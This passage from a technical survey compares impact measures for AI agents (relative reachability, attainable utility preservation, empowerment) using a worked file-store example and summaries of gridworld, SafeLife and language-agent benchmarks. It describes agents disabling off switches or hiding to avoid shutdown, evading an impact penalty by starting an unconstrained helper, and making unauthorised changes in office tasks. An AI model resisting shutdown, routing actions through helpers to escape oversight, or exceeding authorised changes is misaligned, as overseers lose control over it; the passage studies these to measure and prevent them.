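Relative reachability grades an action, whereas efficacy belongs to an agent, including one that never uses its permission to delete. One way to get from actions to agents is to take the largest penalty among all the actions that an agent's permissions allow:

capacity in s = the maximum, over permitted actions a, of d(state after a; state after waiting)

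Krakovna and colleagues do not take this step, which is added so that their measure can grade agents as POWER does. The table gives the resulting scores in N and includes some extra sets of permissions.

| Agent in N | No discounting | γᵣ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0 | 0 |
| Editor | 0 | 0.03 |
| Editor that can't revert | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Agent that can only wait or delete | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Administrator | 2/3 | 0.63 |
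| Administrator that can restore a backup | 0 | 0.06 |

The read-only agent scores 0 even if a colleague's script keeps changing the files, because the agent's only action is the baseline. Unlike POWER, the measure also makes the permission to delete stand out.

The scores for permissions are odd in other ways. An editor's score rises from 0 to 1/3 when it loses the ability to revert, because it can no longer undo its edits. POWER never rises when an agent loses a permission. An agent that can only wait or delete could never have reached D, so it scores half as much as the administrator, although the company would lose the same database. The score is closer to measuring how far an agent could limit its own future options than to measuring control.

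An evaluator could avoid both oddities by calculating reachability for the company's staff instead of the agent. If the staff can edit, revert and delete, and there is no discounting, both editors score 0 and both agents that can delete without a backup score 2/3. The evaluator should also consider sequences of actions, since an agent may be able to do with fifty small deletions what it can't do with one command.

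### What scores nothing

Without discounting, the editor and the read-only agent both score 0. An editor that could replace every price on the company's website would also score 0, as long as it could put the old prices back. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix would distinguish these agents. Discounting helps only a little, because the penalty for a reversible change depends on how many steps it takes to reverse, not on what happens in the meantime. The administrator with a backup scores 0.06 if restoring takes one step, even if customers can't use the service during that step. For a real deletion, the score would depend heavily on whether a backup exists and who can restore it.

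Creating new possibilities scores nothing either. If only the agent changes the file store, no action can add to the states it can eventually reach, since it could already reach them by taking that action first. If the environment also changes by itself, an action can preserve states that would otherwise be lost, but a penalty for losses alone doesn't count this. DeepMind Safety Research make this point about rescuing the vase. This omission probably explains the failure with the off switch, since an agent that disables the switch keeps options it would have lost when the episode ended. Penalizing gains as well as losses prevented this failure, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a penalty may discourage useful changes.

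Suppose a fault is about to wipe the database, and the agent can stop it. Without discounting, the penalty for stopping it is 0 for the administrator and 1/3 for the editor. The editor has no permission to delete, so saving the database makes X unreachable for it, and the formula counts the loss of X like the loss of any other state.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value some states much more than others. A weight of 0 on X would remove the editor's penalty. If the customer database's states had a hundred times the weight of a scratch copy's states, the penalty for deleting the database would be a hundred times the penalty for deleting the copy. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Krakovna said that a measure of impact probably can't be useful without some information about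 human preferences. One example in the interview was an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if there was something special about the water.

The exact calculation also needs a reachability value for every ordered pair of states. The file store has nine such pairs, but a folder of 20 files with two possible versions each has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. In an appendix, they also give a version that counts reaching a similar state as a partial success. This would suit a restored file that differs from the original only in its timestamp.

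Their experiments used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Even with a simulator, doing nothing can be a poor standard for comparison. If a self-driving car on a winding road did nothing, it would crash, so spilling coffee inside it would incur no penalty. If an agent's job is to run the nightly backups, doing nothing would stop them. Krakovna told AXRP that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but not in the real world.

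### Future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) motivates the use of reachability by arguing that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for still being able to complete a possible future task. Each task is to reach a single goal state, so its value equals the discounted reachability of that state. All states are equally likely to be the goal.

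This average value could serve as a measure of capacity. Without discounting, it is the share of states that the agent can reach, which in N is 1/3 for the read-only agent, 2/3 for the editor and 1 for the administrator. POWER gives the same numbers if every goal rewards exactly one state and all such goals are equally likely. Used this way, the future-task proposal is equivalent to POWER with that reward distribution, and the administrator's score in N again does not reflect that deletion is permanent.

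However, using the average as an extra reward gives the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi, since some future tasks might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In deterministic environments, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability. In the file store with a discount rate of 0.9, the value is 0.93 after waiting, 0.90 after editing and 0.30 after deleting. Compared with waiting, editing lowers the value by 0.03 and deleting lowers it by 0.63, which match the earlier penalties.

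The exact version with a baseline avoided both interference and side effects in every gridworld where the researchers could run it. It ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, where an agent that used a neural network to estimate the values caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. This puzzle is still far simpler than a company's file system.

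The 2020 paper also reverses the earlier preference for the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalises opening the door, but once the door is open the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close it. If the agent is instead compared with one that never left the house, it can avoid the penalty by closing the door. This change of baseline brings back the risk of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to prevent that, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact.

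Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite this paper for the "reversibility thresholds" that might be added to their efficacy matrix, but the paper argues that reversibility alone is too coarse. A reward for being able to return to the starting state treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire as equally bad. A threshold based on relative reachability would at least distinguish the two, if someone had decided which states to include.

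### Undoing what a tool-using agent has done

For tool-using agents, researchers mostly ask whether a particular action can be undone, rather than considering the full set of states. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a tool call from 0 to 1 by searching for further calls that would reverse it. The search needs a handwritten description of which tools reverse which, under what conditions, and at what loss, such as a cancellation fee. The weakest step determines the score, and the system blocks calls that score below 0.8. In tests with six models on three kinds of customer-service task, average task reward rose in only 8 of 18 combinations. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so these results give little evidence of whether the scores are accurate.

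*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes, from no effect (333 tools) to irreversible (115). These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and changed 73, moving most of those towards irreversible.

Their conditions for exact restoration are more useful than the counts. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the person or system responsible for the action must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state. The last condition is easy to miss in an MDP. Emailing a file to a competitor changes nothing in the file store, so relative reachability would register it only if the states also recorded who had read the file.

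Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent has edited it. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. This is a practical example of the problem with the starting-state baseline, since returning to the starting state can undo other people's legitimate changes along with the agent's mistake.

Even the narrower question of whether an error can be fixed is often hard to answer. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that AI agents had made in simulated environments and checked whether the available tools could fix each one. They demonstrated a fix for 57 and proved that 15 could not be fixed, but could not settle the other 57.

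Twelve models then continued from these errors. The best model completed 16% of its recoveries without help and 27% with a repair plan. A complete recovery also requires finishing the task, so these rates understate how often the models fixed the error itself. Still, 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix went uncorrected in every model's runs. Reachability assumes the best possible policy, as POWER does, so it would count those fixes as available. An editor that is allowed to revert but never manages to is in practice the same as the editor that can't revert, so it should score 1/3 instead of 0.

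## Attainable utility preservation: how an action changes what can be achieved

Relative reachability penalises an action only for making states harder to reach. But many goals involve more than reaching one particular state, and an action can make a goal easier as well as harder to achieve. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an action for increasing or reducing the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. These goals are separate from the agent's task and are used only to measure this change.

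Turner and colleagues assume that designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong reward function and correct it later. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place is easy to redirect, but if it has broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The agent can't protect the correct goal directly, because nobody has specified it yet. However, broken equipment hinders most goals someone might have for a factory. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many other goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

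### The penalty, goal by goal

The penalty for taking action a in state s is:

PENALTY(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

Qᵢ is the optimal Q-value for goal i, so each term is the difference in value between acting now and waiting now, assuming the agent then pursues goal i optimally. Taking the absolute value makes both losses and gains positive.

Suppose the administrator is in N, γ is 0.9, and there are three auxiliary goals. Each gives a reward of 1 for every step in one of the three states and 0 elsewhere.

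| Auxiliary goal | Q if it waits | Q if it edits | Change | Q if it deletes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in N | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| Be in D | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Be in X | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty | | | 1.8 | | 18 |

In the first row, the agent collects 1 for the current step whatever it does. If it waits, it can stay in N, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If it edits, it must spend the next step in D before returning to N, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If it deletes, it never gets another reward.

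The penalty is 2γ for editing and 2γ/(1 − γ) for deleting. The penalty for deleting is therefore ten times the penalty for editing at γ = 0.9, and 100 times at γ = 0.99, where the penalties are 198 and 1.98. Editing delays a goal by a step, which loses at most one step's reward. Deleting can lose a reward at every later step, which makes its penalty larger by a factor of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

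*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a general version of this. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any goal, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). This bound is 1 when k is 1 and approaches 1/(1 − γ) as k grows.

The full objective subtracts a scaled penalty from the reward for the task:

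SCALE(s) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of Qᵢ(s, wait)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Turner and colleagues use 0.67 by default. In N the scale is 26.2, so editing costs the administrator 0.05 and deleting costs 0.46. An administrator that earned a single reward of 1 for deleting the database would still do it.

Scaling is needed because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. Doubling them all would double the penalty without changing what the agent can do. Dividing by SCALE corrects for doubling, but not for adding a constant. If every auxiliary reward rises by 1, the agent's best policies and the unscaled penalty of 18 stay the same, but SCALE rises to 56.2 and the scaled penalty for deletion falls from 0.69 to 0.32. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action, which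 avoids this problem. If the designer divides by the penalty for editing, the scaled penalty for deletion is 10 with or without the added constant.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues use an example about shutdown to justify penalising an agent for becoming more capable. Suppose operators are about to switch off a robot, which could avoid this by hiding in the factory. A robot that is off can't pursue any goal, so hiding raises its Q-value for nearly every auxiliary goal compared with waiting. If only losses counted, the robot could hide without penalty. Counting gains as well gives it a large penalty for avoiding shutdown. It also receives a large penalty for switching itself off unprompted, because that lowers its Q-values.

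Relative reachability is a special case of AUP. It has one auxiliary goal for each state, limits the Q-values to between 0 and 1 so that they measure discounted reachability, and counts only losses. If we leave out the gains in the table above, the penalties are 0.9 for editing and 17.1 for deleting. These are 27 times the relative reachability penalties of 0.033 and 0.633, so the two measures differ here only in scale.

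If gains and losses keep their signs, the sum is 0 for editing and −16.2 for deleting. POWER averages over goals in this way, so an edit leaves it unchanged, whereas AUP penalizes the edit. This difference may matter little for training. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) used two gridworlds to test a penalty that kept the signs, and the agent behaved just as it did under AUP.

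### Delayed effects and the gridworld experiments

The Q-value for waiting is calculated as if the agent will act optimally from the next step, so it can hide delayed effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1, because an agent that waits at the first step can still disable it at the second. If the penalty instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default γ of 0.996.

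The same thing could happen if the administrator scheduled a script to delete the database at midnight. The agent could still cancel the script, so its attainable utilities would barely change and the penalty would be close to 0.

Turner and colleagues address this with a rollout, the correction for delayed effects described in the previous section. They compare the Q-values after the agent has stayed idle for several more steps, when it is still on in one future and off in the other.

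Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps, and the agent earned 1 for completing its task, with a hidden penalty of 2 for causing the side effect. By default, AUP used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agents learned the Q-values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. The researchers averaged the performance of the version without rollouts over 50 trials.

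| Gridworld | Side effect | AUP with rollouts | AUP without rollouts | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushes a crate into a corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumps into a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disables the off switch | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Offset | Rescues a vase, then puts it back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Interference | Stops a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

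Without rollouts, the agent left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1, but then it never completed a task that ended the episode. Ending an episode reduces every auxiliary Q-value to 0, so the scaled penalty is λ, which is more than the reward of 1 for finishing.

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests because it used a different baseline from AUP and counted only losses. Versions of AUP with one or the other of these features failed the corresponding test, so the failures were not due to relative reachability's use of single-state goals. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. The experiments support those two design choices more than they support using attainable utility instead of reachability.

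In Options, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that optimal values for different goals tend to rise and fall together. The file store example may help explain why a few goals can be enough. A random goal gives X the highest reward one time in three. When it does, the penalty for deleting is at most 0.9, which is no higher than the penalty for an edit can be. The chance that all five goals give X the highest reward is only 0.4%.

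Turner and colleagues later checked whether preserving random goals also preserves goals that the agent never saw. They let agents act for ten steps in Options and Damage, then calculated how well each could pursue a new goal from there. In Options, the AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty for 780 of 1,000 new random goals. In Damage, it did better for only 493, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why. The new goals came from the same uniform distribution as the auxiliary goals, so this was a fairly easy test.

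### SafeLife

The gridworlds have at most a few dozen states. Turner and colleagues next tried AUP in SafeLife, a set of test environments with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it, and it can change how a pattern develops just by walking past.

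In three of the tasks, the agent earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas, and in a fourth, for removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds about 4 points.

No agent could learn Q-values for a goal that gave each of billions of states its own random reward, so Turner and colleagues let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into a single number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward. A second network learned Q-values for this reward over a million steps. The agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty, for 3.9 million steps in most cases.

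The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

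A simpler method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks where little changes by itself, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. AUP had the advantage of leaving the agent free to make changes it could easily reverse, such as moving a crate.

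In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well but four or eight worked worse, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. They also suspect that the penalty sometimes helped the agent learn its task, since the agent learned faster once the penalty began. SafeLife is therefore reasonable evidence that AUP is useful in training, but much weaker evidence that the penalty measures an agent's effects, because it isn't clear which ability the compressed number represented.

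### Scoring agents with AUP

As with relative reachability, the largest penalty among an agent's permitted actions can serve as a score for the agent. These are the scores in N with the three auxiliary goals and γ = 0.9:

| Agent in N | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| Read-only | 0 |
| Editor | 1.8 |
| Administrator that can restore a backup | 2.61 |
| Editor that can't revert | 9.9 |
| Agent that can only wait or delete | 9.9 |
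| Administrator | 18 |

This ranking is closer to what a company would want than the ranking by POWER. The editor scores above the read-only agent because its changes count even though it can reverse them, and deletion stands out. Oddly, as with relative reachability, an editor's score still rises when it loses the ability to revert.

AUP also detects new abilities, but the change it measures is small. If waiting leaves the environment unchanged, the agent can always take the same action one step later, so acting now gains it at most one step's reward for any goal, whereas a loss can be as large as γ/(1 − γ).

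For example, suppose the editor can open a document that contains the administrator's password. Opening it raises the Q-value for being in X from 7.29 to 8.1, a gain of only 0.81, because an optimal agent would have opened the document at the next step anyway. If the Q-values described an editor that didn't know about the document, the gain would be 8.1. To detect an agent acquiring new abilities, an evaluator should therefore estimate what the actual agent would achieve, as in the policy-relative version of POWER.

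The scores also depend heavily on the auxiliary goals. If the only goal were to be in X, deleting the database would score 0.9 and editing would score 0. An evaluator could make the scores account for consequences by choosing goals that the company cares about, such as producing the monthly invoices or answering a customer's question about an old order. Similarly, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot that had already learned to handle vases, clean and operate equipment could use the Q-values from those tasks as its auxiliary goals.

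Calculating the Q-values is the main practical obstacle. Exact methods fail even in SafeLife, where learning approximate values took a million steps for each goal. An open-ended software environment is far larger and includes people whose responses nobody can compute.

An evaluator could still make a rough estimate from sandbox runs, as with POWER. The agent would take the action in one copy of the environment and wait in the other, then pursue the same auxiliary goal in both. With five goals and ten repetitions of each, scoring one action would take 100 runs. *Planarian* (2026) describes software for this purpose, which can branch and roll back an agent's environment, including local and remote state. But an email to a real customer can't be rolled back, so the evaluator would have to simulate the customer.

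### Objections and replies

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) surveys the difficulties with penalties like these, including the problems with do-nothing baselines described in the previous section.

They also point out that many environments are chaotic. If small disturbances grow, every action leads to a very different future than waiting would, so every action looks harmful. Lowering λ until the agent acts may also allow real damage. One reply is that AUP compares what an agent can achieve, so two futures can differ in many details without any penalty. SafeLife is chaotic, and the AUP agent still did its tasks there. This reply is weaker if the auxiliary goals give a random reward to every detailed state, because then any difference might affect the penalty.

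In another of their examples, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Lindner and colleagues accept that AUP could distinguish the two if its auxiliary goals reflected what people value. But designers would then have to specify those values correctly, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

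Rollouts cause a further problem because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its first action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that jumps and, in the rollout, can't prepare to land. Similarly, a software agent that takes a database offline for an upgrade would be penalized as if it were going to leave it offline. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent would do next instead. That would solve this problem, but the penalty would then depend on the agent's intentions as well as its capacity.

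They warn that a designer who gradually lowers λ may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. Such concerns about choosing λ matter less when measuring efficacy, because we can report the penalty without weighing it against any task.

A more basic objection is that AUP protects the wrong party's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the futures AUP preserves are the agent's own. If an agent locked every employee out of the file store but kept its own access, its attainable utilities could stay unchanged, making the penalty 0.

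An agent might also avoid the penalty by acting through another agent. It could start a helper with instructions to stay out of the way if the first agent ever pursues an auxiliary goal. The first agent's attainable utilities then don't change, so it incurs no penalty for starting the helper. From then on, the first agent can wait, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the helper acts unconstrained by the penalty.

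The first agent escapes the penalty completely only if it gives up control of the helper or limits what the helper will do on request. If it can still give the helper orders, the helper's abilities add to what the first agent can achieve, and the penalty counts them. But a tool-using agent can often start other agents or leave a script running with fixed instructions, so an evaluator would also need to count what those agents and scripts can do. Turner acknowledges in the 2022 dissertation that the work offers no reliable way to prevent agents from seeking power.

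### Side effects of language model agents

Nobody seems to have calculated AUP's penalty for a language model agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most research on such agents looks for side effects during evaluation. This research does not use Q-values.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as a side effect. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, also commenting on a linked internal ticket would be a side effect. The baseline is therefore what the user asked for, so there is no need to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

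The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful runs. The 12.8% figure overstates how often an agent completes its task but also makes unauthorised changes, because it includes ambiguous tasks. In these tasks, the agent should have asked a question before changing anything, and the benchmark counted every run as successful. Without them, 4.1% of successful runs had unauthorised changes. Across all tasks, the rate ranged from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models completed similar shares of their tasks.

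The benchmark also shows the trade-off between avoiding side effects and completing tasks, which λ controls in AUP. Telling three of the models to ask for confirmation reduced side effects by 52–71%, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13–17 percentage points.

These figures measure how often agents exceed their instructions, rather than how much they could do. The benchmark also ignores severity, so posting an unnecessary comment and cancelling a whole series of meetings each count as one violation. AUP would distinguish the two if some of its auxiliary goals depended on the meetings.

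Waghmare and Sufi, whose classes of reversible tools the previous section described, also have a rule that depends on what an agent has already done. Once an agent has read any data, the rule treats every call that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. In recordings of 29 successful attacks on agents in which they could identify the harmful action, the rule flagged that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes flagged it in 18. All 11 additional detections depended on treating retrieving a web page as a possible leak. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

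AUP could explain why such a rule makes sense. Reading a customer's record changes no file, but it brings the agent a step closer to a state in which an outsider has the record. The penalty would include this effect only if one of the auxiliary goals rewarded that state, and an evaluator who chose only goals the company wants would leave that goal out.

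## Empowerment: control measured in bits

Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions can determine what the agent later observes, using the mathematics of communication channels. It needs no goals, whereas POWER depends on a reward distribution and attainable utility depends on a list of auxiliary goals. Researchers have estimated a version of empowerment for language model agents, which the next section covers.

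### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose an editor in N tosses a coin, then edits on heads and waits on tails. A colleague who hasn't looked at the file store has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the editor did, the same as about the toss. Looking at the store removes all of it, because the state is D after an edit and N after a wait, so the state carries 1 bit of information about the action. If the editor instead edits nine times in ten, the colleague can already make a good guess, and looking provides only 0.47 bits.

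Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. For an action A and a resulting state S, it is:

I(A; S) = the sum, over all actions a and states s, of p(a) × p(s|a) × log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability of state s after that action, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. If the action doesn't affect the state, p(s|a) equals p(s), so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0.

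Now suppose the edit command silently fails half the time. If the editor still tosses a coin, the mutual information falls to 0.311 bits, because finding the store in N no longer reveals whether the editor waited or tried to edit. It rises slightly, to 0.322 bits, if the editor tries to edit 40% of the time, and no other frequency does better. This maximum is called the channel capacity:

C = the maximum, over all choices of p(a), of I(A; S)

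Capacity depends on what each action leads to, not on how often the agent takes it, so it separates control from coincidence. Suppose a colleague edits the draft only on rainy days, and a read-only agent checks the weather forecast only on rainy days. The agent's behaviour then carries information about the state of the draft but has no effect on it. To calculate the capacity, we treat the agent's actions as chosen freely, whatever the weather, and get 0 bits.

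### From channels to agents

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, apply this idea to an agent and its environment. The agent's actions are the input to the channel, and a later reading of its sensors is the output. An agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ(s) = the maximum, over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, of I(action sequence; observation after n steps)

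Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a rule that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its task. They summarise the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

In a deterministic world, the formula is much simpler. The mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions, and here that remainder is zero. The uncertainty about the outcome is largest when all k reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ k bits. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes this as a measure of how many distinguishable states the agent can reach.

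These are the one-step scores for the file agent, assuming it can see which state the store is in:

| Version | In N | In D | In X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Administrator | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |

The editor has three commands, but from N both waiting and reverting lead to N, so there are only two outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The administrator has three outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

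POWER with uniform rewards ranks these agents in the same order, because here it too depends only on the number of outcomes. Empowerment has the advantage that an agent with no control scores 0 instead of 1/2. It also keeps rising where POWER levels off. An agent with a thousand outcomes has about 10 bits of empowerment and one with a million has about 20, while their POWER scores are 0.999 and 0.999999.

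Empowerment, like POWER, does not depend on what the outcomes are. Permission to edit adds 1 bit, and permission to delete adds only 0.585 bits because it is the third option. An agent that can only wait or delete has 1 bit, the same as an agent that can only wait or edit.

Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on a large grid where it could stay put or move one cell at a time. It could reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment was log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. When they added a box that the agent could push, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because each combination of positions for the agent and the box counted as a separate outcome. But if the agent couldn't perceive the box, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it could still push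 the box.

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately define what an agent does solely by what the agent perceives. As a measure of efficacy, this definition gives some strange results. An administrator whose only feedback is the message "command received" has an empowerment of 0 but can still delete the database. An agent that emails a customer list to a competitor may never observe any consequence. An evaluator who wants to measure effects on a company should therefore use the state of the company's systems, including who has read what, as the output instead of the agent's observations.

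### A scale from 0 to 1

In a footnote to the 2025 version of their framework, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment to measure an agent's level of control. They describe an impact variable, η, that runs from 0 to 1, and attribute it to Klyubin and colleagues. Agents that only observe have an η near 0. They call impact constrained when η is below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 up to 0.67, and comprehensive from 0.67 to 1.

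Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 paper reports empowerment in bits, with results from 2.807 to 4.322, and contains no scale like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. All of these results would exceed that scale's maximum of 1, as would the administrator's 1.585 bits. The editor's 1 bit would equal the maximum.

To get a number between 0 and 1, someone has to divide by a maximum, and there are several to choose from:

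| Divide by | Editor in N | Administrator in N |
|---|---|---|
| The most its own permissions allow | 1 (comprehensive) | 1 (comprehensive) |
| The administrator's maximum, 1.585 bits | 0.63 (intermediate) | 1 (comprehensive) |
| The maximum for a store with 20 files, 20 bits | 0.05 (constrained) | 0.08 (constrained) |

Dividing by an agent's own maximum is useless for comparing permissions, because any agent that can reliably use what it has scores 1. Dividing by a shared maximum preserves the differences, but the score then depends on how much of the surroundings the evaluator includes. In the last row, the three-state store is assumed to be a small part of a larger store with 20 files, each with two possible versions.

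The cut-offs are reasonable in the larger store if the agent has enough time to change every file it can access. An agent that controls k files then has k bits, so it needs 7 of the 20 files to reach the intermediate band and 14 to reach the comprehensive one. The cut-offs look much less reasonable in terms of outcomes, because an agent that controls 14 files can produce fewer than 2% of all possible arrangements.

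Adding 20 unused files would halve this agent's score, moving it from comprehensive to intermediate, without changing anything it can do. An agent that controls only one of the original files scores 0.05, even if that file contains the customer records. The other half of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, how much the environment matters, would have to correct for these distortions, but their matrix rates whole environments rather than the parts an agent can change.

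According to the same footnote, empowerment approaches zero for agents that only observe, since they can't modify their environment. This is true of the read-only file agent, which can only wait, but not of a read-only agent that can choose what to look at. If it can open any one of a thousand files with different contents, its choice determines what it sees next, and its empowerment by the 2005 definition is about 10 bits. Such an agent should be rated E.0, but it would score far above the administrator. Using the state of the file store as the output, as suggested above, makes its score 0.

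### Knowledge and preferences in a T-maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to classify agents as having low, intermediate or high agency. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions to get the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Their example is a simplified T-maze, a standard laboratory task in which an animal chooses between a left and a right arm.

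One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once the agent enters an arm, it cannot leave, so it keeps observing whatever it found there.

| Situation | Distinguishable actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
| In either arm | 1 | 0 bits |
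| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

At the start, going left and going right each give a 50% chance of cheese and a 50% chance of a shock. Because their outcomes are equally likely, they count as a single action, and visiting the cue is the only alternative. In the trap, every action leads to the same observation. After the agent has seen the cue, one arm leads to cheese, the other leads to a shock, and staying at the cue leads to seeing it again.

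Visiting the cue changes the agent's knowledge but not the maze. Similarly, finding the administrator's password in a document changes only what the editor knows. Wilson and colleagues therefore distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each outcome, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs. An administrator that wrongly believes it lacks permission to delete has 1.585 bits of objective empowerment and 1 bit of subjective empowerment.

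Wilson and colleagues give their agent accurate beliefs about the maze, so they treat the two as equal in this example. But someone who could see where the cheese was would calculate 1.585 bits from the start, because each of the three actions would have a certain and different result. An evaluator must decide whose uncertainty to use. Using the agent's own may understate what it could do after a little research, while using an all-knowing observer's treats the agent as able to enter passwords it doesn't know.

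The maze also shows why it matters whether the agent can react to what it sees. According to Salge and colleagues, most calculations of empowerment are open-loop, meaning that the agent must choose all its actions in advance. Over two steps, an open-loop agent in the maze has only 1 bit of empowerment, because it must choose an arm before it sees the cue. If it can choose its second action after seeing the cue, it has 1.585 bits. Tool-using agents constantly read the result of one call before making the next, so open-loop scores will tend to understate what they can do.

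Empowerment can be potential or actual. Potential empowerment assumes that the agent is free to take any action, while actual empowerment takes its preferences into account. Wilson and colleagues use the example of a football player with the ball in front of an open goal. The player could send the ball in many directions, so potential empowerment is high, but a player who wants to score will do only one thing, so actual empowerment is low. Similarly, an agent in the maze that always wants cheese has an actual empowerment of 0, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese.

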